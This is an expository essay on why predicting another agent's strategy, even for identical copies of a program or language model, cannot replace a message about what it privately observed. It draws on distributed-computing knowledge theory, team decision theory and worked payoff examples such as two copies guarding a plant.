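# Why predicting another agent's strategy does not replace being told what it has observed

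## Knowing how an agent reasons and knowing what it has seen

Agents coordinate when they separately choose actions that fit together. Game theorists, philosophers and the computer scientists who design distributed systems (networks of machines that share a task and mostly communicate by sending messages) all study this problem. They all have to distinguish between two things that one agent may know about another. It may know how the other reasons, meaning what the other would do in any situation, and it may know which situation the other is in. People usually learn both together, because they learn how their friends think in the same conversations in which they hear what happened to them. A computer program can know the first without the second. For example, two copies of a program can work out everything about each other's reasoning, but one may have a sensor that the other cannot read.

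Researchers in distributed computing have long asked how far knowing how an agent reasons can replace knowing its situation. AI developers face the same question when they assign several copies of one language model (a program that learns to write from a large body of text and can act through what it writes) to the same job.

### Strategies and observations

A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's action for every observation it might make. An observation is what the agent has seen or received up to the moment it acts. If the strategy is *s* and the observation is *o*, the action is *s*(*o*). Halpern (2018) describes the same idea in computer science terms in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*. At every moment an agent is in a local state, which holds all the information it has access to. A protocol is a function from local states to actions, or to probabilities over actions if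 the agent randomises. "Essentially, a protocol is just a strategy," he writes. An agent must therefore behave the same way at any two points where it has the same information.

Someone who knows an agent's strategy *s* knows how it would respond to every possible observation. To predict its actual response, they also need to know its observation *o*, unless it responds the same way to every observation.

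In Halpern's description of poker, a player's local state might contain the cards he holds, the bets so far, other cards he has seen and whatever he knows about the other players' strategies. The cards and the knowledge of strategies are separate items. A player who knew his opponent's strategy perfectly would know that she raises with kings and folds with nothing, but before she bet he would not know whether she held kings. Once she bets, he can work out which hands would have led her to make that bet. Knowing her strategy is therefore very useful, but he can use it to learn about her cards only after he observes something she does.

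### Identical code, simulation and common training

Mutual prediction means that each agent can work out the other's strategy. This ability can come from shared code, simulation or common training, which differ in what they supply.

If two agents run identical code, each can know the other's strategy exactly. They may still act differently, because they may have different information. *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* (2023) treats a problem in which two agents must use the same strategy, and solves it by imagining a coordinator who gives both the same map from private information to action. Each agent applies the map to its own private information, so their actions may differ. Shared code guarantees the same output only for the same input, and programs that use random numbers may not have the same input. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in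 a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) counts a machine's coin tosses as part of its history, along with its initial state, its messages and its clock readings. Two copies that toss their own coins may therefore have different histories from the first toss.

Simulating A does not tell B what A has observed. B can run A's program, but the program needs A's observation as input. If B does not know that observation, B can only run the program on every observation A might have made, which reproduces the table of responses. Further thought does not help either, and *Global Coherence* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose a team exchanges messages for any number of rounds, and each message is a deterministic function of the sender's initial observation and the earlier messages. By induction on the rounds, the whole transcript is a function of the team's combined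 initial observations, so the team takes the same final actions in any two worlds that give it the same observations. The proof holds for a team of any size, including a single agent that deliberates alone for as long as it likes and simulates whomever it likes.

B can know what A has observed without a message from A in two cases, but neither is really a counterexample. If B reads the running A's memory, rather than its code, it gets A's observation, but information is still flowing from A to B in the ordinary way. If A is deterministic, starts from a state that B knows and takes in nothing from outside, B can compute everything A has seen by simulating it.

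Two models that learned from the same data may respond alike without being identical, so each can predict the other only approximately. But their training also gives them shared background knowledge, such as what words mean, what counts as an obvious choice, and how often certain machines break down. This knowledge can make a lot of coordination possible. The economist Thomas Schelling's example is a couple who lose each other in a department store with no agreement on where to meet. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), both love cappuccino, so each expects the other at the coffee bar, and they meet there without exchanging messages. This works because both have noticed that they are apart. Now suppose that only the husband learns of a fire next to the coffee bar. He can still predict that his wife will go there, and he can go and fetch her.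 But she can't infer the fire from knowing how he thinks, so she has no reason to go to the exit instead.

The same distinction arises with language-model agents. *GenCoord* (2026) studies pairs of agents that share a basic vocabulary of skills and rules but have different views of the task. It calls information private when the partner cannot observe it but needs to know its consequences to choose compatible work. In one example, a workcell can run in two processing modes that yield the same product but require different agents to do the crafting and different objects to change hands. Suppose the two modes are equally likely, an agent's view is the same in both, and no route is acceptable in both. Then the agent succeeds at most half the time, since any route it picks is right for at most one mode. If one mode is more likely, the limit is that mode's probability, so knowing the base rate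 helps. The limit does not depend on the skills the agents share.

### Belonging to a community and being present at an event

Halpern and Moses draw on an older version of this division, from a 1981 paper by Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall about how speakers refer to things. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Clark and Marshall describe two basic ways a group can gain common knowledge. One is membership of a community. Licensed drivers, for example, have common knowledge of what a red traffic light means. The other is being present together at an event, which Halpern and Moses illustrate with a well-known puzzle.

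Several children are playing, and some of them have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. The children answer simultaneously and truthfully, and they reason perfectly. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Both answer "no" the first time. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said "yes" the first time. So she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say "yes" the second time. Alice and Bob already knew that at least one child was muddy, since each could see the other. Yet without the announcement they would keep answering "no" forever, because Alice could not rule out that Bob saw no mud, and in that case Bob would have said "no" too. If the father had instead told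 each child in secret, it would not have helped them.

The children can reason equally well in every version of the story, and they know the same things about one another's ability to reason. The versions differ in whether all the children were present when the father spoke.

According to Halpern and Moses, community membership in a distributed system corresponds to information "inserted into" the processors before they enter the system. Shared code is information of this kind, and so is whatever two models have in common from their training. Halpern and Moses find no such easy counterpart for presence, because it is not obvious how to simulate a public announcement by passing messages. Coordinating at a traffic light requires both knowing the rule and seeing the light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a pedestrian who causes a small traffic jam by crossing against a red light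 she has not noticed. She presumably knows the rule as well as the motorists do, but unlike them she has not seen the light.

Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, still separates communal common ground, which rests on generic knowledge that people share with many others they will never meet, from personal common ground, which rests on specific experiences that people had together. He calls the two "fundamentally different" and adds that chatbots can establish only limited personal common ground because they have no biography to draw on. He is writing about chatbots that talk to people, and he also doubts that they belong to cultural communities in the way dentists do. The generic knowledge of two copies of one model overlaps more completely than that of any two dentists, but his point about personal common ground still applies to them, because two running copies did not experience any event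 together during training.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, and his definition requires both shared reasoning and a shared basis. The agents must share "rationality, inductive standards and background information", so that whatever one of them can infer from a state of affairs, the others can infer too. The basis is a state of affairs that everyone knows holds, that anyone who knows it holds knows everyone else knows too, and from which everyone can infer the fact in question. Agents who can predict each other have almost all the shared reasoning this requires. But if only A has seen an event, the first condition for a basis fails, because B does not know that the event has happened.

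Seeing something together may not give two agents common knowledge of it. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, discuss a case by the philosopher Harvey Lederman in which two ideal reasoners look at the same sailboat. Its mast is 300 cm tall, and each judges height with a margin of error of 10 cm. Each must therefore allow that the mast looks 290 cm tall to the other, who would then have to allow that it looks 280 cm tall to the first, and after about twenty steps the height drops below 100 cm. Strictly speaking, the two never have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, although nearly anyone would call that fact public. Bozdag and Roy answer that Lewis's notion of common knowledge survives, since it requires only reasons to believe, and an agent can allow that something is possible without having a reason to believe it. Whether or not their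 answer is right, it is safer to define publicity by what the agents observe than by an endless chain of knowledge about each other's knowledge.

### Private events, public events and channels

A public event is one that all the agents observe and see each other observe. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives a handshake and the tick of a global clock as examples of events that reach every party at the same moment. A private event is one that only one agent observes directly. It need not involve secrecy or conflict, since A may be eager to tell B everything but have no means of doing so.

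A channel is any route by which a private event can change what the other agent observes before it must act. Messages are the obvious case, but visible actions, such as the poker player's bet, are also channels. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that agents without a means of communication may have to infer each other's private information from their actions. Live access to the other agent's state is a channel, and so is shared memory. Halpern and Moses point out that if processors' knowledge rests on the contents of one common memory, whatever any of them knows is common knowledge among them all, so none of them knows anything the others don't. A physical side effect can also be a channel, though perhaps a poor one, as when a fault in one room dims the lights in the next.

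*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) separates knowing that a partner exists from knowing what the partner has been told. Pairs of coding agents work at the same time from the same starting code. In some runs an agent does not know that it has a partner, in some it knows but cannot communicate, and in others the two can exchange messages. In a further condition, each agent is given its partner's requirement word for word.

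### Two copies guarding a plant

A small example will serve for the rest of the argument. A and B are copies of one program, and each guards one half of an industrial plant. With probability 0.1 a fault occurs, and only A's sensors register it. Each copy must then either shut down its half or leave it running, and B must decide before anything A does can reach it. Both copies receive the same payoff, so neither has a reason to deceive the other:

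| | Both shut down | Only one shuts down | Neither shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault (probability 0.1) | +10 | −5 | 0 |
| No fault (probability 0.9) | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The copies know the table, the probabilities, each other's code and the joint protocol, which fixes both copies' strategies in advance. B can therefore compute exactly what A would do if there were a fault and if there were none. But B cannot tell whether there is a fault, because its sensors read the same either way. A knows whether there is a fault and that B has seen nothing unusual, so A can predict B's action exactly, or the probability of each action if B randomises.

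Suppose that the right joint action depends on an event that only one agent observes, and that no information about the event reaches the other agent before it must act. The claim to be tested is that the other agent's action then cannot depend on the event, however well the agents predict each other. If it randomises, the probabilities of its actions cannot depend on the event either.

The claim covers only private triggers. Copies that share a clock can all shut down at five o'clock without communicating because, as Halpern and Moses observe, a global clock makes it common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. The claim also does not apply to an alarm that both copies hear and know that both hear. Without a channel, B can still base its choice on how rare it knows faults to be. To refute the claim, one would need a single system in which B shuts down more often when there is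 a fault than when there is none, although the fault changes nothing that B observes.

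## Proofs that knowledge of a private event needs a message

The proof of the claim about the two copies is short, but it requires exact definitions of what an agent has observed and what it knows. Halpern and Moses define both, and most later authors writing about knowledge in distributed systems have used their approach.

### Runs, histories and knowledge

Halpern and Moses model a system as the set of all runs that can occur when the agents follow their joint protocol. A run is one complete execution, from time 0 onwards. The plant has a run in which a fault occurs at noon, another in which it occurs at 12:10, and another in which no fault ever occurs. A point is a run together with a time. At every point, each agent has a local history, made up of its starting state, its messages so far and any clock readings. Sensor readings belong there too, because the history must include every event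 the agent could have observed.

An agent's view is the information it retains from its history. For an agent with perfect memory this is the whole history, and for a forgetful one it may be only the current contents of its memory. Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if it has the same view at both. An agent knows a fact at a point if the fact is true at every point it cannot distinguish from that one.

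Suppose a fault occurs at noon. One minute later, B's history is the same as it would be at that time in the run without a fault. "There has been a fault" is true in one run and false in the other, so B does not know whether there has been a fault. A knows, because A's history contains the sensor reading.

Common knowledge in this model can be pictured as a graph, where a line joins two points if some agent cannot tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge at a point if it is true at every point reachable from there along any number of lines. In the plant, one of B's lines joins a point with the fault to a point without it, so the fault is not common knowledge.

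### How much prediction the model already allows

The agents in these proofs can work out each other's strategies better than any real program could, so the result does not depend on limiting that ability. The system contains only runs that follow the joint protocol, so if A's strategy is to shut down when there is a fault, "if there is a fault, A shuts down" is true at every point. Anything true at every point is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses note that this would hold even if the agents had the same view at every point and so could not tell any two points apart.

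Knowledge in this sense also requires no computation. If B's history contains the product of two very large primes, B "knows" the primes, because they are the same at every point where B has that history, even if no computer could find them in a thousand years. Halpern and Moses accept that this makes the definition a poor guide to what a processor with limited computing power can do. But it is the right definition for proving impossibility, because if processors cannot perform an action with all the knowledge that their complete histories support, they cannot perform it at all. So a better simulator, a longer chain of reasoning or a closer match between the two programs would not give B any knowledge that it does not already have in the model.

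### The indistinguishability lemma

The lemma is about two runs of the same joint protocol. A's sensor registers a fault in only one of them, and everything else that comes from outside the agents is the same, including B's starting state, the clock readings and any failures. If nothing about the difference reaches B by a certain time, B has the same history in both runs up to that time and therefore does the same thing.

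With two agents, the proof is almost immediate. With many agents, the news could travel indirectly through other agents, so the proof has to rule out every route. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) gives a full proof for agents that share a clock and whose messages take one time step to arrive. The private event is one agent's initial value, 0 or 1. The proof also has to account for silence, because an agent can learn something from not receiving a message.

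We say the news has touched an agent if a chain of messages or informative silences leads from A to that agent. A silence is informative if the sender would have sent something at that moment in some other run. The proof shows, one time step at a time, that every untouched agent has the same history in both runs.

At time 0 only A's state differs, so the statement holds for everyone else. Suppose it holds up to time t, and consider an agent that is still untouched at time t + 1. Its history was the same in both runs at time t, so it can differ now only if the agent receives different messages. Any untouched sender had the same history in both runs and follows the same protocol, so it sends the same messages in both. A touched sender cannot have sent the agent a message in the first run, because that message would have touched the agent. It cannot have sent one in the second run either, because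 its silence in the first run would then have been informative and would also have touched the agent. So the agent receives the same messages in both runs, and its history is still the same.

The proof does not depend on how well the agents reason. It would still hold if B started with A's source code, since the code is the same in both runs, but not if B could read A's memory while A ran.

Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, use a principle that turns the lemma into a limit on action. If a fact must be true whenever an agent performs some action, the agent must know that fact when it acts. Suppose the plant's operators forbid B to shut down unless there is a fault. Then B may shut down only when it knows there is a fault, and without a channel it never knows, so it never shuts down. If the operators want B to be able to shut down without a channel, they must accept that it will sometimes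 do so when nothing is wrong.

### Random choices and faint evidence

Randomising does not help B. Halpern and Moses restrict their proofs to programs that do not randomise, but they remark that the results extend straightforwardly to random protocols. If the coin tosses are fixed in advance, the lemma applies to each possible sequence of tosses. Each sequence is as likely with a fault as without one, so B is equally likely to shut down in either case. The argument still holds if A and B use the same coins, as long as the tosses are independent of the fault.

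One can also state the result without runs. Let *s*(*o*) be the probability that B shuts down when its observation is *o*. Then

P(B shuts down | fault) = the sum over all *o* of P(*o* | fault) × *s*(*o*),

and the same formula holds with "no fault" in place of "fault". The factor *s*(*o*) is the same in both because B's strategy takes only *o* as its input. If every observation is as likely with a fault as without one, the two sums are equal.

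Information theorists express this with mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another and is zero exactly when the two are independent. If B's observation has zero mutual information with the fault, so does anything B computes from it. More generally, computing on an observation cannot increase its mutual information with the fault, a result known as the data-processing inequality.

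This form also covers weak evidence. Suppose the lights in B's room dim during 30% of faults and 10% of the time otherwise. If B shuts down exactly when they dim, it is 20 percentage points more likely to shut down during a fault. No other strategy gives a larger gap, since the gap is 0.2 × (*s*(dim) − *s*(bright)) and the probabilities *s*(dim) and *s*(bright) must lie between 0 and 1. Knowing A's strategy perfectly would not widen the gap.

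### Chains of messages

The lemma describes what happens when nothing arrives. Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How processes learn*, ask what must have happened if an agent has learned something. They study processes (running programs) that have no clocks and communicate only by messages. Two computations are "isomorphic" for a process if its own sequence of events is the same in both, which is their version of indistinguishability.

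Suppose A does not know some fact, and later B knows that A knows it. Chandy and Misra prove that a chain of messages must have run from A to B in between, perhaps through other processes. More deeply nested knowledge needs a longer chain, so for C to know that B knows that A knows the fact, the chain must run from A through B to C. If A wants to be sure that B has heard, a chain must also run back from B to A. For the same reason, generals whose messengers may get lost can never become certain enough to attack together.

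They also work out which events can change what a process knows about facts that other processes control. Receiving a message never destroys such knowledge, sending one never creates it, and an internal event (a step of the process's own computation) does neither. B's simulation of A consists entirely of internal events, so the theorem covers it too.

One of their examples distinguishes between what a process can work out from the rules and what it has to be told. Five processes stand in a line and pass a single token back and forth between neighbours, starting at the left end. When the middle process holds the token, it knows that its left neighbour knows that the leftmost process does not have it. The middle process learned this by receiving the token from that neighbour. It also knows that its right neighbour knows that the rightmost process does not have the token. It could have worked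 this out before the token moved, because the token cannot reach the right end without passing through the middle.

Chandy and Misra prove a matching theorem about losing knowledge. If B knows a fact that A controls, the fact cannot become false until B has sent a message. For example, if B holds the only key to a cupboard and knows that it is shut, nobody else can open it until B hands over the key. A fault can occur without any message from B, so B can never know that there is no fault. Even with a steady stream of reports, B would be unsure about A's sensor at the moment when the reading changes.

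Chandy and Misra warn that most of their results do not hold when the model includes time, so an agent with a clock may be able to learn things without receiving a message.

### Clocks and deadlines

The tick of a shared clock is a public event, and the lemma shows why it cannot replace a message about a private one. B's history at five o'clock differs from its history at four, but the clock reads five whether or not there is a fault, so B does the same thing either way. The University of Washington's *Lecture 9* (2026) makes the same point about two armies that agree beforehand on an hour to attack. Their plan is a fixed schedule, so the decision cannot depend on anything either army finds out on its hilltop.

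*On Interactive Knowledge with Bounded Communication*, by Ben-Zvi and Moses, gives an example in which Alice knows at ten in the evening that Bob is in bed because he always goes to bed by 9:30. She needs no message, only his routine and a clock. Knowing his strategy is enough here because his bedtime does not depend on anything she has missed. If Bob stayed up whenever his sister called, Alice would have to know whether his sister had called. Ben-Zvi and Moses therefore state their theorems for spontaneous events, which nothing in the system determines in advance.

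A shared clock helps more when agents can also send messages. Halpern and Moses imagine two processors, R2 and D2. A message from R2 reaches D2 either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and both know this. R2 has to wait ε seconds after sending before it can be sure that D2 has the message. D2 cannot tell whether the message was delayed, so it has to allow that R2 sent it just now, and wait another ε seconds to be sure that R2 is sure. Every further level takes another ε seconds, so the sending never becomes common knowledge. If the two share a clock and R2 writes the time of sending into the message, the sending becomes common knowledge ε seconds after that time. D2 still learns of the sending from the message, and the clock lets both processors know when the message must have arrived.

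Deadlines can also replace some messages. Suppose a message takes at most *b* minutes, and Alice, Bob and Charlie have agreed that Alice will write to the other two every minute until she learns some piece of news. If she learns it and stops writing to both at the same moment, Bob will know within *b* minutes. Charlie will also know by then that Bob knows that Alice knows, although Bob and Charlie have never exchanged a message. In Chandy and Misra's setting, which has no clocks, Charlie could have learned this only through Bob.

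Ben-Zvi and Moses prove that a weaker kind of chain is still necessary. For one agent to know of a spontaneous event at another's location, a chain of messages, expired deadlines and the passing of time at each agent must link the event to that agent. The agent cannot know of the event before the chain reaches its location. In the plant, B must act before anything A does could reach it, so any deadline would expire too late to help.

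### Silence as a message

Bob learns from Alice's silence because he receives her letter in one run but not in the other. A could inform B in the same way by sending an "all clear" every minute and stopping when there is a fault. Nataf and colleagues count a silence as a message only if the sender would have sent something at that moment in another run, so B learns nothing from A's silence if A never writes to B.

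B must know A's strategy to learn anything from a missing "all clear", because otherwise B does not know that A should have sent one. Two copies of one program could settle on such a code without discussing it, provided each would choose the same one, but they would still need a channel that could have carried a message.

Using silence to convey an event can be cheap if the event is common. In an example from Nataf and colleagues, sending news from its source to its destination in ordinary messages costs $1,001 because the last link is expensive. A protocol that uses silence for the usual news costs $2 in an ordinary run and at most $3,003 in a bad one. If there are 2 bad runs for every 100 ordinary ones, the 102 runs cost at most $6,206 with silence and $102,102 without it.

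If A might have crashed, however, a missing "all clear" means only that there is a fault or that A has crashed. That may be acceptable, since shutting down is probably sensible either way. The opposite code, in which A writes only when there is a fault, is more dangerous, because if A crashed, B would take its silence to mean that the plant was healthy.

Goren and Moses show how a group can overcome this. Suppose at most *f* machines can crash. If *f* + 1 machines have each promised to raise the alarm unless a certain fact is true, and none of them does, at least one of them must be working, so the fact is true. They call such a group a silent choir. *Silence* also contains a converse. If a machine learns another's starting value without a chain of actual messages from it, in a run where nothing fails, then more than *f* machines, including the one where the value began, must already have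 known it. The others in that group must have learned it through actual messages. If only *f* machines had known the value, the listener could not rule out that it was different and that every machine that knew it had crashed before telling anyone. *Fire!* (2021) notes that silent choirs also work when faulty machines can behave arbitrarily, though a message that arrives may then be false.

Nataf and colleagues found that a silent choir is necessary but not sufficient. In their example, a source with the value 1 tells a helper its value, and the helper messages the destination unless it has heard "1". If one machine may crash, the destination learns nothing from the helper's silence, because the helper may have crashed. If only the source's rule is changed, so that it would have written directly to the destination had its value been 0, exactly the same messages are sent as before. But the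 destination is now missing two messages, and one crash can explain only one of them, so it knows that the value is 1. The destination receives nothing in either case, and it learns the value only because it knows the source's rule.

### Common causes

A storm can break the plant's equipment, and B can see storms from its window. Suppose storms occur 10% of the time, and the chance of a fault is 55% in a storm and 5% otherwise, so the overall fault rate is still 10%. If B shuts down whenever it sees a storm, it shuts down in 55% of cases with a fault and 5% of cases without one. B is now much more likely to shut down when there is a fault, although the fault changes nothing that B observes.

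This is a counterexample if the claim requires only that no channel run from the fault to B. The lemma still holds, because it compares two runs that differ only in the fault. The storm is the same in both, so B does the same thing in both. It shuts down during storms that break nothing, and it keeps running when a fault occurs in calm weather. The probabilistic form does not apply, since B's observation is no longer independent of the fault. So the claim needs the stronger condition that none of B's observations is evidence about the fault. Ben-Zvi and Moses build this into their model by assuming that the external inputs of different agents are uncorrelated.

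If both agents see the storm and see each other see it, the storm is a public event, and they can coordinate on it as they would on a clock. A storm that only B sees is private to B. Shared training is also a common cause, but it comes before the fault, so B cannot learn from it that a fault has occurred today.

### Is the lemma trivial?

The lemma can be useful even if it only means that a program gives the same output when it gets the same input. Halpern and Moses introduce two of their own lemmas as "trivial". One of them states that if an agent has the same history at two points, a fact is common knowledge in its group at both points or at neither. They use this lemma to prove that common knowledge cannot arise over unreliable links.

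It is indeed trivial that the same input gives the same output. Checking that the input is the same takes more work, so the proof had to cover every chain of messages and silences and treat the storm separately. The objection gives no reason to doubt the result, and anyone who finds the lemma obvious should also accept that copying A's program into B cannot replace a sensor.

Chandy and Misra use the lemma to show that processes without time limits cannot detect one another's failures, since a stopped process looks the same from outside as a slow one. They also show that detecting that a computation spread over several machines has finished takes, in general, at least as many extra messages as the computation itself sent. A machine that has gone quiet may be unable to tell whether the others have finished, so it sometimes has to send a message while work is still going on.

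Goren and Moses apply the same reasoning to databases that must all commit to a transaction or all abandon it. A database may commit only if every other one has voted yes, so by their principle it must know that they all have. With ten databases, of which at most two can crash, the minimum is 11 messages when all vote yes and nothing fails. Goren and Moses prove that any protocol that doesn't use silence to convey information needs at least 18. An earlier 11-message protocol took 14 rounds to reach a decision, and theirs takes three.

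## Models of what a missing channel costs

Without a channel, B cannot respond to the fault. The two copies may lose a lot, a little or nothing as a result, depending on how common faults are, how bad each mistake is and what else B can observe. Economists worked out how to calculate such losses in the 1950s, when they began to study the value of information to an organisation whose members know different things.

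### A team with one payoff

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner founded this line of work, known as team theory. One of its first papers was *Team Decision Problems*, which Radner and Marschak circulated in 1955 and published in a statistics journal in 1962. Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, describes the subject as decision-making by agents who each have partial information and partial control but share a utility function. The theorist looks for the best joint protocol by choosing everyone's strategies together, in advance, to maximize the average payoff. Each agent knows the whole protocol, so it can predict the others' strategies perfectly and lacks only their observations.

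The two copies guarding the plant are a team of this kind. A can shut down always, never, only when there is a fault or only when there is none. B's sensors read the same in every case, so B can only shut down always or never. That makes eight pairs of fixed strategies, and these are the ones worth considering:

| A shuts down | B shuts down | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 0 |
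| On a fault | Never | 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 |
| On a fault | Always | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5 |
| Always | Always | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 |

The other four pairs earn between −9.5 and −4.5, so the best joint protocol is for both copies to do nothing, even when A sees a fault. Knowing B's strategy helps A, because A can predict that B will keep running and that shutting down alone would lose the pair 5. But it can't raise the pair's payoff above 0.

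With a perfect channel, both copies shut down exactly when there is a fault and earn 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the value of the channel is 1 per decision. One bit is enough, and A could convey it by shutting down in B's view. Control theorists, including Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, call a team's information structure nonclassical when one agent's action affects what another observes, but the other has no access to the information behind that action.

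If each message lowers the payoff by *c*, the choice of code affects whether the channel is worth using. If A writes only when there is a fault, it sends a message in a tenth of cases, and the channel is worth using as long as *c* is below 10. If A instead sends an "all clear" whenever there is no fault and stays silent otherwise, it sends a message in nine cases out of ten, and the channel is worth using only if *c* is below about 1.1. The second code is safer, however, if A might crash.

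### How the value depends on the base rate

Now let faults occur with probability *p*. With a perfect channel, the copies earn 10*p*. Without one, B either never shuts down, in which case the best payoff is 0, or always does. If B always shuts down, A should join it when there is a fault, since +10 is better than −5, and keep running otherwise, since −5 is better than −10. That earns 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 5. The value of the channel is the difference:

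10*p* − max(0, 15*p* − 5).

The channel is worth 10*p* up to *p* = 1/3, because without it the copies do nothing and miss every fault. Above 1/3 it is worth 5(1 − *p*), because without it B shuts down every time and the only loss comes when nothing was wrong. The value is 1 at *p* = 0.1, peaks at about 3.33 at *p* = 1/3, then falls to 0.5 at *p* = 0.9 and to zero when a fault is certain. Knowing the base rate can therefore replace most of the channel when the event is nearly certain. When the event is very rare, the channel is worth little because there is little to gain.

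The channel is worth 2.5 when *p* is 1/2, less than at 1/3, even though a report from A removes the most uncertainty at 1/2. The channel's value depends on whether the report would change what B does and on how much that change is worth, and the number of bits in the message measures neither. If shutting down alone carried no penalty, B could always shut down, A could join it when there was a fault, and the channel would be worthless at any value of *p*.

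### A sensor of B's own

Suppose that *p* is 0.1 again and that B has a sensor that fires in 80% of faults and 5% of the time otherwise. A still sees every fault but not B's sensor. If A shuts down on a fault and B shuts down when its sensor fires, then:

- when there is a fault, they earn 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7 on average
- when there is none, they earn 0.05 × (−5) = −0.25 on average
- overall, they earn 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × (−0.25) = 0.475.

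An imperfect sensor thus recovers nearly half of what a perfect channel would add.

The signal has to be fairly accurate, though. If it occurs in a fraction *h* of faults and a fraction *f* of other cases, the pair earns an average of 1.5*h* − 0.5 − 4.5*f* by acting on it, which is positive only if *h* is greater than 1/3 + 3*f*. The dimming lights (30% and 10%) carry information about the fault, but the pair would lose 0.5 on average by acting on them. Acting on the storm (55% and 5%) earns 0.1 on average.

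A can also gain from seeing B's sensor. In the 2% of cases where a fault occurs and B's sensor stays quiet, A shuts down alone and loses 5. If A could read B's sensor too, it would leave its half running in those cases, and the pair would earn 0.575 instead of 0.475. So with this sensor in place, a channel from B to A is worth 0.1, and a channel from A to B is worth 0.525. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems*, another early work in the field, includes this kind of comparison in its subject. Its abstract mentions choosing what each decision may depend on alongside choosing the decision rules.

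### Shared random numbers

Two copies of a program can easily share a list of random numbers, but this does not help them in the plant. For any particular list, the copies follow some fixed pair of strategies, so their expected payoff is an average over fixed pairs and cannot be higher than the payoff of the best pair. For example, if the copies use a shared coin to choose between doing nothing and the pair that earns −3.5, they earn −1.75 on average, which is less than they would earn by always doing nothing. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, use the same argument to prove that teams whose members randomise separately can always do as well with some fixed joint protocol, even over many steps.

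The CHSH game, a puzzle from physics, shows the limits of shared random numbers when both agents have private information. It is named after the initials of four physicists who proposed a related experiment in 1969. A referee tosses one coin for A and another for B, and shows each agent only its own coin. Each agent then answers "yes" or "no". They win by giving different answers if both coins are heads, and by giving the same answer otherwise.

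If both agents always answer "yes", they win 75% of the time, and no fixed pair of strategies does better. A better pair would have to win in all four cases. A's answer to tails would then have to match both of B's answers, and A's answer to heads would have to match B's answer to tails. All four answers would be the same, so the agents would lose when both coins were heads. By the averaging argument, shared random numbers cannot raise the 75%. They can only spread the losses, so that the agents win 75% of the time whichever coins the referee shows them, whereas a fixed pair loses every time on at least one combination.

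If A can send B one bit, they always win. A tells B which side its coin shows and always answers "yes", and B answers "no" only if both coins are heads. The channel raises their chance of winning by 25 percentage points.

Agents that share a pair of entangled quantum particles can exceed the 75% limit, winning about 85% of the time if they measure the particles in the right way. This still gives them no channel, because B's answers are equally likely to be "yes" or "no" whatever A's coin shows. So the claim under test still holds, but agents without a channel can sometimes do better than shared code and shared random numbers allow.

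### When one bit is far from enough

Suppose the two copies want to meet, and each has a calendar of *n* slots that the other cannot see. They must find a slot that is free in both calendars or establish that there is none. Computer scientists call the yes-or-no version of this problem disjointness. It is hard because of how much the copies have to tell each other.

One solution is for A to send its whole calendar, which takes *n* bits, and for B to answer. No fixed protocol that always gets the right answer can do much better. Consider the cases in which B is free exactly when A is busy, so they share no free slot. There are 2ⁿ of these, one for each calendar A might have. Suppose two of them produced the same conversation. Each copy's messages depend only on its own calendar and on what the other has sent, so the conversation would also be the same if A had its calendar from one case and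 B had its calendar from the other. In at least one of the two ways of mixing the calendars like this, the copies do share a free slot, but they would conclude that they had none. So the 2ⁿ cases need 2ⁿ different conversations, and some of those must be at least *n* bits long.

This argument already grants each copy the other's code. If the copies can tolerate a few mistakes, shared random numbers also help enormously with some problems. To check whether two calendars are identical, the copies can use shared random numbers to pick a random set of slots, and A can tell B whether it is free in an odd or an even number of them. If the calendars differ, this exposes the difference half the time, so ten repetitions miss it less than once in a thousand and take only about ten bits for a calendar of any length. Disjointness, however, requires a number of bits proportional to *n* even with shared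 random numbers and an error rate of one in three, by a well-known theorem.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and ordinary calendars may be much easier. Suppose that each slot is free with probability 1/2, independently in each calendar. The copies can go through the slots in order, each sending one bit to say whether the slot is free. On average they find a common free slot at the fourth attempt, after eight bits, however long the calendar is. Without any channel, they succeed a quarter of the time if both go to the first slot, and a third of the time if each goes to its own first free slot. A known base rate and a better strategy therefore help here, but much less than exchanging eight bits.

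### Decisions over time

The copies in the plant decide only once. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines the standard model for agents that work together over many steps, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action based on all its observations so far. The actions together determine the team's reward and influence the next state. Oliehoek and colleagues assume that a planner computes the joint protocol beforehand from the whole model and hands it to the agents. While they act, each agent knows only the joint protocol and its own history.

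Their main test problem has two agents facing two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with treasure. At each step, each agent can open either door or listen. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, and neither agent can observe what the other hears or does. In the usual version, the pair gains 20 if both open the treasure door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door and loses 100 if they open different doors. If one opens a door while the other listens, they gain 9 for the treasure or lose 101 for the tiger. If both listen, they lose 2.

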